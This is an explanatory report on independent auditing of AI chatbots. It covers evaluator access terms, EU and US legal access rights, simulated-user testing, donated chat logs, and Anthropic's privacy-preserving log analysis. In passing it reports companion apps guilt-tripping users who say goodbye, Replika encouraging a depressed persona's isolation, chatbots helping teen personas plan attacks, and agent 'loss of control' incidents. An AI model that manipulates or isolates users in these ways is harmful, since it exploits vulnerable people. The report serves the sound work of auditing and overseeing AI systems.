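Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

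The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such ban evidently does not cover whole organisations, though it could cover individual staff.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing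 confidential information without the company's consent.

These replies are consistent with much of what the sources described. Anthropic's approval right over new evaluators is a form of editorial control, and the company has since made it part of a system with three levels of access. SecureBio, on the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator on the top level, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

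Even when auditors have the right to publish, readers may be unable to check their report. In November, METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This work began before the embedded programme and under different terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

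In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which evidence they have to take on trust.

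An auditor of private conversations could ask for a contract that lets the company remove users' words, but not figures, from the report. The report can still be convincing without quotations from users if it includes the counts and the error rate of the classifier that produced them. If either were removed, readers would have only the auditor's opinion.

### What happened in the Hugging Face inquiry

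The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how such terms can change during an investigation. According to Reuters, the original plan was for two days at OpenAI, but the researchers spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Under the original plan, they would have drawn their conclusions from incomplete records.

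METR and Redwood Research, which produced the report, changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, apart from these edits and OpenAI's redactions, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions.

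Auditors' worry about losing future access does not come from any contract clause, so better drafting won't remove it. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord, which AI companies signed in September, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. Auditors with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether a company will let them back in.

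### Conditions under the GDPR

A contract between a company and an auditor cannot remove the rights of the people whose data appears in the conversations. In the EU, those rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives private auditors no right to access personal data, and even when the company and the auditor are both willing, they must meet its conditions before the company shares any.

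Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data. A company could ask each user for consent, which is practical for volunteers but not for a random sample of millions. If a law requires the audit, the company can rely on that legal obligation. Otherwise, the most likely ground is legitimate interests. The audit must then serve a real purpose that can't be achieved less intrusively, and the company must judge that users' interests do not outweigh that purpose.

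Conversations about health, religion, politics or sex life need a further justification under Article 9, such as explicit consent, or scientific research if EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. Legitimate interests does not qualify. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers information that reveals such facts indirectly. Article 9 may be the hardest condition for an audit of lonely users to meet, because people who confide in a chatbot are likely to mention their health.

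**Purpose limitation.** Users write messages to get replies, and an audit uses those messages for a different purpose. The company has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, considering the link between them, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for users and the safeguards. The GDPR treats scientific research with proper safeguards as compatible. A university study would qualify more easily than a commercial compliance check.

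Under **data minimisation**, the auditor may receive only the data her question requires, so a precise question helps legally as well as statistically. She might need only the last few messages of each conversation to find out whether the chatbot uses guilt when someone says goodbye. Finding out whether it becomes possessive over three months requires the history, but probably not the user's name, payment details or uploaded files.

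A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data for a controller, under a contract and on documented instructions. An auditor who chooses her own questions and methods looks like a controller, so she needs her own legal basis and normally has to tell people that she holds their data, unless that would take disproportionate effort. She could avoid some of these duties by acting as the company's processor, but then she would be working on the instructions of the company she is auditing.

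The company can get round this by running the auditor's questions on its own computers and handing over only totals. The GDPR still applies to the company's analysis, but not to the results if they are truly anonymous.

Public authorities have stronger powers. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data-protection regulators can carry out audits and demand access to all the personal data they need for their tasks. However, they use these powers to enforce data-protection law, so their audits may not address other harms, such as a chatbot that handles data lawfully but manipulates its users.

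### Rights of access under newer laws

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers apply to a national regulator for access to non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must also help explain systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or minors, or assess what the company does about them.

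If the regulator approves the request, the company has to provide the data. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator can then change the conditions, for example by requiring the researchers to work in a secure environment. Article 40 comes closest in European law to giving researchers a right to see inside a service, and the company does not choose which researchers get access.

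Article 37 of the DSA requires the same services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. Auditors must have access to all relevant data and premises, and the company must publish the report, although it can remove confidential information. Conversations could be relevant to the audit, but the auditor has to justify seeing them, and the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

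These rights apply only after the European Commission has designated a service. X and Google Search are designated, so the duties extend to AI features built into them. The Commission opened an investigation into X over its chatbot Grok in January 2026. ChatGPT is a harder case because the DSA has no separate category for chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. A researcher who wants ChatGPT data would need to check the Commission's current list before relying on Article 40.

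Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

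Article 92 concerns access to the model and does not mention users' conversations. The Commission can separately demand information it needs to assess compliance. This might sometimes include usage records, but the GDPR's limits would still apply. An outside researcher can't use either power herself and can take part only if the Commission appoints her.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A duty to undergo an audit does not by itself entitle the auditor to read users' chats. If the audits mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, an auditor could do much of the work with policies, test results and incident reports. The law may therefore not give someone investigating emotional manipulation access to conversation logs.

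### Testing without an invitation

An auditor can also open an ordinary account and test the chatbot without telling the company. She doesn't need access to anyone's records, but she may break the terms of service, which often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards or to collect outputs automatically. The company could close her account or, in principle, sue her.

Auditors in the United States are less likely to face criminal liability than it once seemed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a computer does not break the federal anti-hacking law merely by using that access for an improper purpose. In 2022, the Department of Justice also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law. But this policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it was written for research into security flaws, so it might not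 cover a study of whether a chatbot flatters its users.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for such work. The technical promise matters more in practice, because a company can quickly end a study by suspending an account, without going to court. Neither promise would give researchers the right to read other people's conversations.

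### Twenty million conversations in court

In a copyright case, a court issued the largest known order to hand over chatbot conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. This obligation lasted until late September. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details.

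OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that a complete conversation reveals more about someone than a single prompt and reply. The publishers answered that they could not test OpenAI's defence using only conversations OpenAI had selected. The court agreed that conversations without copied text could still matter, because they bear on OpenAI's claim that its use of the articles was fair. An auditor also needs ordinary conversations, because she can't calculate how often bad ones occur from the bad ones alone.

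Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order would restrict who could see it. In December, she refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, so OpenAI still had to produce the sample. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls are secretly recorded.

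The protective order probably protects users more than the de-identification does. Wen and Li's experiments showed how often a model could still identify people from transcripts after their names were removed, and a sample of 20 million conversations is likely to include many in which users described their jobs, families or illnesses in detail. The order binds the lawyers and experts who read the conversations, but it doesn't make the text anonymous. The users were not parties to the case, and no one asked for their permission.

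The order does not give auditors a general way to get such data. Only parties to a lawsuit can demand evidence from each other, the evidence has to bear on their claims, and the protective order stops them from reusing it for a study of manipulation. A case about an AI system's behaviour could produce more relevant records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If that case reaches the exchange of evidence, the state could demand records of what the agents did, and some of those records might become public at trial.

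## Testing from outside without the company's records

An auditor without a contract or court order can still open test accounts, ask users for copies of their own conversations, or study conversations that other researchers have published. However, automated testing may break the company's terms of service.

### Building a simulated user

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, discourages lonely users from leaving. She starts by writing a persona, a description of the person her test account will represent. The template in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has blanks for gender, age, home city, race, education and political type. She could add a line about loneliness and create two personas that differ only in that line. If the app discourages only one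 of them from leaving, loneliness is the likely reason. If the lonely persona were also 20 years younger, she couldn't tell whether loneliness or age explained the difference.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a paired test of this kind on ChatGPT. The researchers told the chatbot from one account that they prioritised gun rights over gun control, and from another that they prioritised gun control over gun rights. A third account, with memory switched off, served as a control, showing how ChatGPT answers when it has no information about the user. Even an alarming result can be hard to interpret without a control. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They would need matching adult accounts to learn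 whether the chatbots treated teenagers differently from adults.

Auditors can also use a known right answer as the control. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data-protection regulator gave four chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, according to Euronews (2025). The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), reported that the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Because each of at least ten parties had the same number of profiles, those two should have come first in no more than about a fifth of cases.

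A fixed script can't respond to what the chatbot writes, so a second language model usually plays the persona. This model tends to write like a chatbot too. In early versions of the test described in *VERA-MH* (2026), the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs per message, thanked the chatbot profusely and noted their moods between asterisks. The developers then instructed the simulated users to leave once the answers stopped being useful, and many quit in apparent frustration. The auditor should also check whether each simulated user stayed in role. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) reports this separately from the chatbot's score, so a badly acted persona doesn't raise or lower that score.

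Because replies vary by chance, each user profile needs several runs. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes 30 profiles, each run three times on each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. That is enough to compare averages, but three runs are too few to learn much about any one profile. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in five would be absent from all three runs about half the time.

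Repeating a test is easiest through an API, a direct connection that lets software query the model, but an API bypasses parts of the app. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the campaign group CCDH opened three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds, sent 20 prompts from each, and then repeated every prompt 20 times through the API. The 1,200 API responses show how the model reacts to the prompts, but they are weaker evidence of how the app treats an account registered as a child's.

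### What test accounts have found

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an audit of almost exactly the behaviour in the example. A language model chatted with six companion apps, and after four replies it sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses to these goodbyes from each app. Two people sorted them by hand and identified six kinds of manipulation, one of which was to imply that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot. On Replika, one of the six apps, the researchers created a new profile for each conversation. This kept the conversations independent, but it also meant that every goodbye came from a user with no earlier conversations with the app.

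Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, gave Replika more history. Their nine personas had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the misogynistic "incel" community. A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible descriptions, and the model playing each persona filled in standard psychological questionnaires to check that its answers fitted the condition. The personas first chatted about family, work and hobbies, then moved on to 25 risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each. Another model scored how well each message fitted the persona and scenario before it was sent, and returned weak messages for up to two rewrites.

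A language model classed 15.2% of replies from the companion app Replika as harmful across 1,674 exchanges. The rate rose to 46.9% when a depressed persona talked about withdrawing from other people, and one reply was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The rate was zero when the persona expressed active suicidal thoughts, so Replika may handle an obvious emergency better than a gradual retreat from friends. Most of the harmful replies were warm in tone. Over 90% of all replies supported or mirrored what the user had written, and when a persona stated an intention to do something dangerous, 71.8% of such replies were harmful. A repeat of the test on Character.AI, another companion app, gave an overall rate of 35.7%.

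The conditions under which harm occurred are better established than how often it occurred. The classifier agreed with human readers on 86.8% of the 250 exchanges they checked, so its errors were nearly as common as the harm it reported. The true rate on Replika could range from about 2%, if every error was a false alarm, to about 28%, if every error was a missed case. The result for withdrawal is based on about 30 replies to two personas. All nine personas came from high-risk groups, so the results don't show whether Replika would have responded any better to an untroubled user.

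Planted facts are easier to score. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika remember. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes such as illnesses and family events, and made the details unusual so that a chatbot was unlikely to guess them. The researchers, posing as these people, mentioned the details during ordinary tasks and later asked for each one three times in a new chat. They used the apps because the APIs have no long-term memory. A language model scored the answers and was right on 99% of a checked sample.

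The researchers then deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Share of direct questions that revealed the planted detail | Saved memories only | After deleting everything |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Because the test compared the same accounts before and after deletion, it is strong evidence that deletion can fail. The exact percentages are less certain. In a second version of the test, the personas pasted in text with phrases such as "remember this", and Copilot's figure after deletion was only 1.9%. Each product had only two personas, so a single account that failed to delete properly could explain much of the difference between the two versions.

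Jarin and colleagues also had to drop Grok, because its bot detection blocked reliable automation, and Mistral's chatbot, because the free version allowed only about 25 messages a day. A company that can recognise test accounts could also treat them differently from real ones.

### How closely simulated users resemble real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, task success and ratings of the service matched those of the people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, while the best model scored 76.0. The models were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at once and, when the agent made a mistake, tried something else without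 complaining, as a person might have done. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones. More capable models were not reliably better at playing people.

The human participants were also acting, since they had instructions about what to book or return. But *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing, including simulator habits that real users don't have. An overly cooperative simulated user makes a customer-service agent look better, but could make a companion app look worse. A real person might change the subject or argue when a chatbot encourages her to skip meals, but Juneja and Lomidze's set-up pushed the persona back to the scenario.

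An auditor can also ask real users to put her questions to their own accounts. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted 13 prompts into their chatbots and copied back the answers. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% in users' accounts. Part of this gap may come from the apps' hidden instructions, which affect every user. The researchers also tried to imitate real accounts through the API. The answers varied too little when they added old conversations from strangers, but at least as much as in real accounts when they added a short profile of the user. However, similar variety doesn't mean that the simulated users got the same answers as the real ones. The auditor learns less from volunteers than she would from their full chat histories, but they reveal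 only the chatbots' answers to her questions.

### Asking users for their conversations

In data donation, users consent to give researchers their own chat records. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can obtain the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT can export an archive of a user's conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues built a website where people could upload this archive after reading about the risks and giving consent. The researchers did not collect the file containing the user's name, email address and phone number. They keep the conversations on secure servers and plan to delete them within three years of the project's end.

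A browser extension can let users remove identifying details before anything leaves their computer. The extension described in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) exported people's Character.AI chats and let them review and redact the text first. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), the researchers' system received the original archives, and software then replaced names and places with generic labels. That collection is much larger, with 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

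The consent form also has to explain what happens if someone changes their mind. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their data, which protects donors if the files leak. But the study therefore could not find and delete a donor's history on request, and it warned people of this in advance.

Karnam and colleagues received about 825,000 exchanges with ChatGPT from 300 people, covering December 2022 to January 2026. Participants earned $5 for their conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files. ChatGPT presented itself in human terms in 47.1% of its messages, and users treated it as human in 22.5% of theirs. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%. If GPT-4o labelled the messages accurately, these people's conversations did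 change, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT led people where they would not have gone anyway.

Donated data can confirm findings that test accounts only suggest. Jarin and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could store personal details that nobody had asked it to remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 80 of the donated histories and found that users had initiated only 4.1% of the stored memories. Donors can also combine records from different companies. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 212 people in India donated their Google and YouTube histories along with their chats. An auditor could use such records to see what people searched for after a chatbot gave them advice.

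### Who donates, and who else appears in the chats

People who donate their chats differ from people who don't. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. When the researchers invited these 767 back for a follow-up, only 425 histories remained. Among the Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions*, single people and those who confided more in the chatbot were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely. An audit of emotional dependence based on donated chats would therefore miss some of the most relevant users. Donors can also delete embarrassing chats before exporting the rest.

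The researchers on that study corrected for these differences with a statistical model of who donates, but the model can only correct for differences they measured. Suppose that 10% of the 767 donors had conversations in which the chatbot used guilt. The rate among all 2,884 participants would be about 3% if none of the other 2,117 had such conversations, and 76% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the donated chats alone can't rule them out.

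Donations also expose people who never agreed to take part. A donor might have pasted in a colleague's email or described her sister's divorce, and her consent doesn't cover either of them. If she redacts the chats herself, she will probably look for her own secrets first. Software can remove names, but Wen and Li's experiments showed that the remaining details can often still identify someone. Karnam and colleagues made donating uploaded files optional, which should keep out some documents belonging to other people, but they also paid $3 for the files. For the question about goodbyes, an extension on the donor's own computer could extract only the last few messages of each conversation. Other questions, such as whether a chatbot isolates a donor from her sister, can't be answered without reading about the other person.

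### Public collections of conversations

An auditor can also use conversations that people have already agreed to make public. The best-known collection is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to collect the conversations (*WildChat*, 2024). The first version had 1 million conversations, and a later one has about 4.8 million. Instead of a name, each conversation includes the user's country, state and hashed IP address, a scrambled form of the number that identifies an internet connection.

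WildChat's users came through Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models, so they are probably more technical than the average ChatGPT user, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). They also knew that others would read their chats, which may have made some hold back. But *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that a free service outside the official app may attract more sensitive or forbidden requests. Nobody can tell from WildChat alone which effect is stronger. Some users also left personal information in their messages.

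Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of users in the larger version had only one conversation. Only 837 of the 2.6 million users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which the researchers required of their own donors. A sample of these heavy users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 among the donors.

Counting users is also unreliable, because one person can have several IP addresses and several people can share one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge unexplained spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses late in the WildChat data. It compares WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, which identify users more reliably through logins and cookies, but outsiders cannot obtain those logs.

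Other collections have different biases. ShareGPT consists of conversations that users chose to share, so dull or shameful ones are probably rare. *Search Arena* (2025) describes 24,000 conversations with chatbots that search the web, and the prompts averaged about a tenth the length of WildChat's. These collections are useful for testing a classifier or making simulated users more realistic, but they are poor evidence about a companion app's memory or a commercial chatbot's current behaviour. Most of the conversations took place on other services or with older models.

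### From what can happen to how often it does

Test accounts give the rate of a behaviour in a particular situation. To get the rate across all users, an auditor also has to know how common each situation is:

overall rate = sum over all situations of (share of replies in that situation × rate in that situation)

Replika's 15.2% rate of harmful replies depends on which scenarios Juneja and Lomidze chose, since the rates for individual scenarios ranged from zero to 62.5%. Suppose the 46.9% rate for withdrawal held for real users. If 1 in 1,000 of Replika's replies went to someone in that state, withdrawal alone would add about 0.5 harmful replies per 1,000. If 1 in 20 did, it would add about 23. Test accounts can't show which of these shares is closer to the real one.

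A test that finds no problem also applies only to the conditions tested. If an app never tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving in 200 simulated goodbyes, an auditor could use the 3/n rule to conclude with about 95% confidence that it does so less than 1.5% of the time, but only in goodbyes like those simulated.

Donated chats show that a behaviour happened to particular people, and often what led up to it, but people who donate are too unusual a group to show how common the behaviour is among all users. WildChat's users are also too unrepresentative for this, and only the company's logs contain the information needed.

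## Putting questions to private conversation logs

An outsider can learn from a company's logs how common a behaviour is without reading any conversations. A language model on the company's own computers reads the conversations and answers the outsider's questions about each one, and the outsider receives only totals and short descriptions. Anthropic has the best-documented system of this kind, which it called Clio in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use the system.

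### From a conversation to a count

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) sets out the steps, and the 2026 pilot largely kept them. An auditor might want to know, for example, what Claude does when people say goodbye.

1. **Sampling.** Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from one product over a fixed period.
2. **Facets.** Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, each of which is a facet. Some facets offer a choice of answers, such as "wished the user well", "asked the user to stay" or "not applicable". Others ask for a rating, or for a sentence on how the assistant responded to the goodbye. A facet can also have a screener, a yes-or-no question that decides whether Claude answers it at all. The prompt tells Claude to leave private details out of its sentences.
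3. **Tallying and clustering.** The system simply counts the fixed answers and ratings. It turns each written sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the sentences into groups, or clusters, by assigning each one to the nearest group centre, moving the centres to the average of their members, and repeating. "Asked her not to go" and "begged him to stay" should end up together.
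4. **Minimum group sizes.** The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Three hundred conversations from two people would fail.
5. **Written summaries.** Claude looks at examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. The system also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that a reader can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.
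6. **Automated privacy check.** A model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. This includes anything that points to a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

The auditor then gets each cluster's description and size, and a breakdown of how its conversations scored on every other facet. She could see, for example, whether Claude asks people to stay more often in long conversations than in short ones. To study a combination of three features, she would need a separate facet for it, because the breakdowns cover only two facets at a time. She also can't track a user across conversations, so she couldn't tell whether a chatbot becomes possessive over three months.

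The process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

### What Anthropic tested in 2024

To check the clustering, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. The system assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. To check privacy, they ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the resulting clusters. The descriptions are too free-form for a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, so the evidence for the system's privacy comes from tests like this one. A team at Imperial College London later tried to identify users from the pilot's data and failed.

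The 94% is a score for recognising topics. Anthropic has since warned that the 2024 paper did not validate facets about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, and that nobody should cite its accuracy figures for them. An auditor who asks whether Claude made a user feel guilty therefore has no published accuracy figure to rely on. Real conversations are also messier than artificial ones written to fit a category. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each conversation can go into only one cluster.

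### How the 2026 pilot ran

Anthropic's partnerships with METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab began in February 2026. Each group wrote its own research questions and turned them into facets, with technical help from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. It then tried the facets on WildChat and could revise them one last time. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final facets before the company ran them on conversations from April and May.

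Anthropic's staff then read every open-ended cluster before releasing the results.

| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people work with AI | How people feel while using Claude | Time saved by coding agents |
| Conversations, all from consumer plans | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | About 250,000 from Claude Code, from users who let Anthropic train on their data |
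| Clusters redacted or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in those clusters | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
| Full write-up | November 2026 | Unfinished in early December 2026 | Unfinished in early December 2026 |

Oxford's figures leave out one facet that Anthropic removed entirely, because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

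The two published accounts of what Anthropic withheld from Stanford don't quite match. Stanford's write-up, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. Anthropic says it released most of the clusters about misuse and withheld only those that described how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic's narrower account is more detailed and probably right, but the difference would matter in an audit of misuse, where the removed conversations could be the most important part of the data.

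The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first write-up. Anthropic could review it on four grounds: users' privacy, information that would help people break its policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic also published the data that each group had received. Readers can use those data to check the researchers' conclusions, but they cannot confirm that the data accurately reflect the conversations.

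### What the three groups found

In the Stanford study, Shao and colleagues analysed 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May. For one facet, Claude rated how much harm a mistake in the task could do, choosing one of four levels or "not applicable" based on whether the outcome could be undone, who would see it and how serious an error would be. Of the conversations with a task to assess, Claude rated 44% as "consequential", meaning that the work affected other people or would be hard to undo, and another 12% as "high stakes", which covered work such as a contract or a regulatory filing.

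Anthropic (2026) summarised the 56% figure as over half of Claude conversations, but it excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess. The share of all conversations is about 37%. Similarly, the finding that Claude "actively teaches" in 67% of conversations excludes the 30% that a screener had removed because the user was not trying to learn anything. Claude taught in 47% of all conversations. Neither correction overturns the finding, but an auditor who reported a rate of manipulation this way could overstate it by half.

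Claude also judged that the user led the work in 72% of conversations. As the stakes rose, people wrote more precise requests, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns for trivial tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones. But people reworked or criticised Claude's output less often on high-stakes tasks than on consequential ones, and more often just asked it to explain. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken human oversight where it matters most.

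Something slowed the user down in 49.7% of conversations. The cause was the model alone in 38.6% of these cases, the user alone in 19.4%, and both in the rest. When users challenged the model's reasoning, 81.5% of conversations ended productively, a higher rate than for any other response. This doesn't show that users should challenge the model more, because people who know enough to argue with an answer may also be better at solving the problem, and the data contain no comparable group who didn't challenge it.

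In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and engaged more intellectually when it was eccentric. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another in much the same way as in a separate study of ordinary web browsing. These associations could run in either direction, since a cheerful user may draw a warmer reply. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation. If a user's friendly tone made it more likely to rate the assistant as warm, the ratings would overstate the link between the two.

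Anthropic had used Claude to estimate, across 100,000 earlier conversations, that AI cut the time a task took by 80%. METR took Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI and compared them to how long the tasks took using different models. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The correlation is useful evidence about which tasks take longer, but not about how much time AI saves. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, its guesses would correlate perfectly with the truth but double the apparent speedup.

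### How the answers go wrong

Anthropic warned its partners about questions that force a verdict on every conversation. Such a question could have seriously distorted the results of the Stanford study. Without the "not applicable" option, Claude would have had to assign a risk level to the 34% of conversations that contained no task. The effect could be much worse for a question about harm, because nearly all the conversations may be harmless and, according to Anthropic, Claude states even a tiny criticism plainly.

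The written summaries tend to be exaggerated. Claude writes them under instructions to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps Anthropic's staff notice real abuse but also makes ordinary conversations look bad. Legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A summary also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in its cluster. An auditor who found a cluster of 3,000 conversations called "emotionally manipulative farewells" could not assume that 3,000 people had been manipulated, or even that most of the farewells were unusual.

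Cluster sizes are also unreliable because k-means may split one behaviour across several clusters if Claude words it differently from one conversation to the next. A second run on the same conversations would also draw different cluster boundaries. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed-choice facets for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for understanding what each category contains. For the goodbyes, the auditor should calculate her rate from the count of "asked the user to stay" and use the descriptions only to learn how Claude asked.

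Even a well-designed facet may produce wrong labels, and outsiders have few ways to check. Shao and colleagues labelled 10 WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and compared their labels with a Claude model's. At first, only 56% of the labels matched. They then rewrote the questions until all the labels matched on the same conversations. This probably improved the facets, but the 100% match is weak evidence of their accuracy, because they had fitted the questions to those examples. Even ten correct answers out of ten on new conversations would have been compatible with an error rate of 26%.

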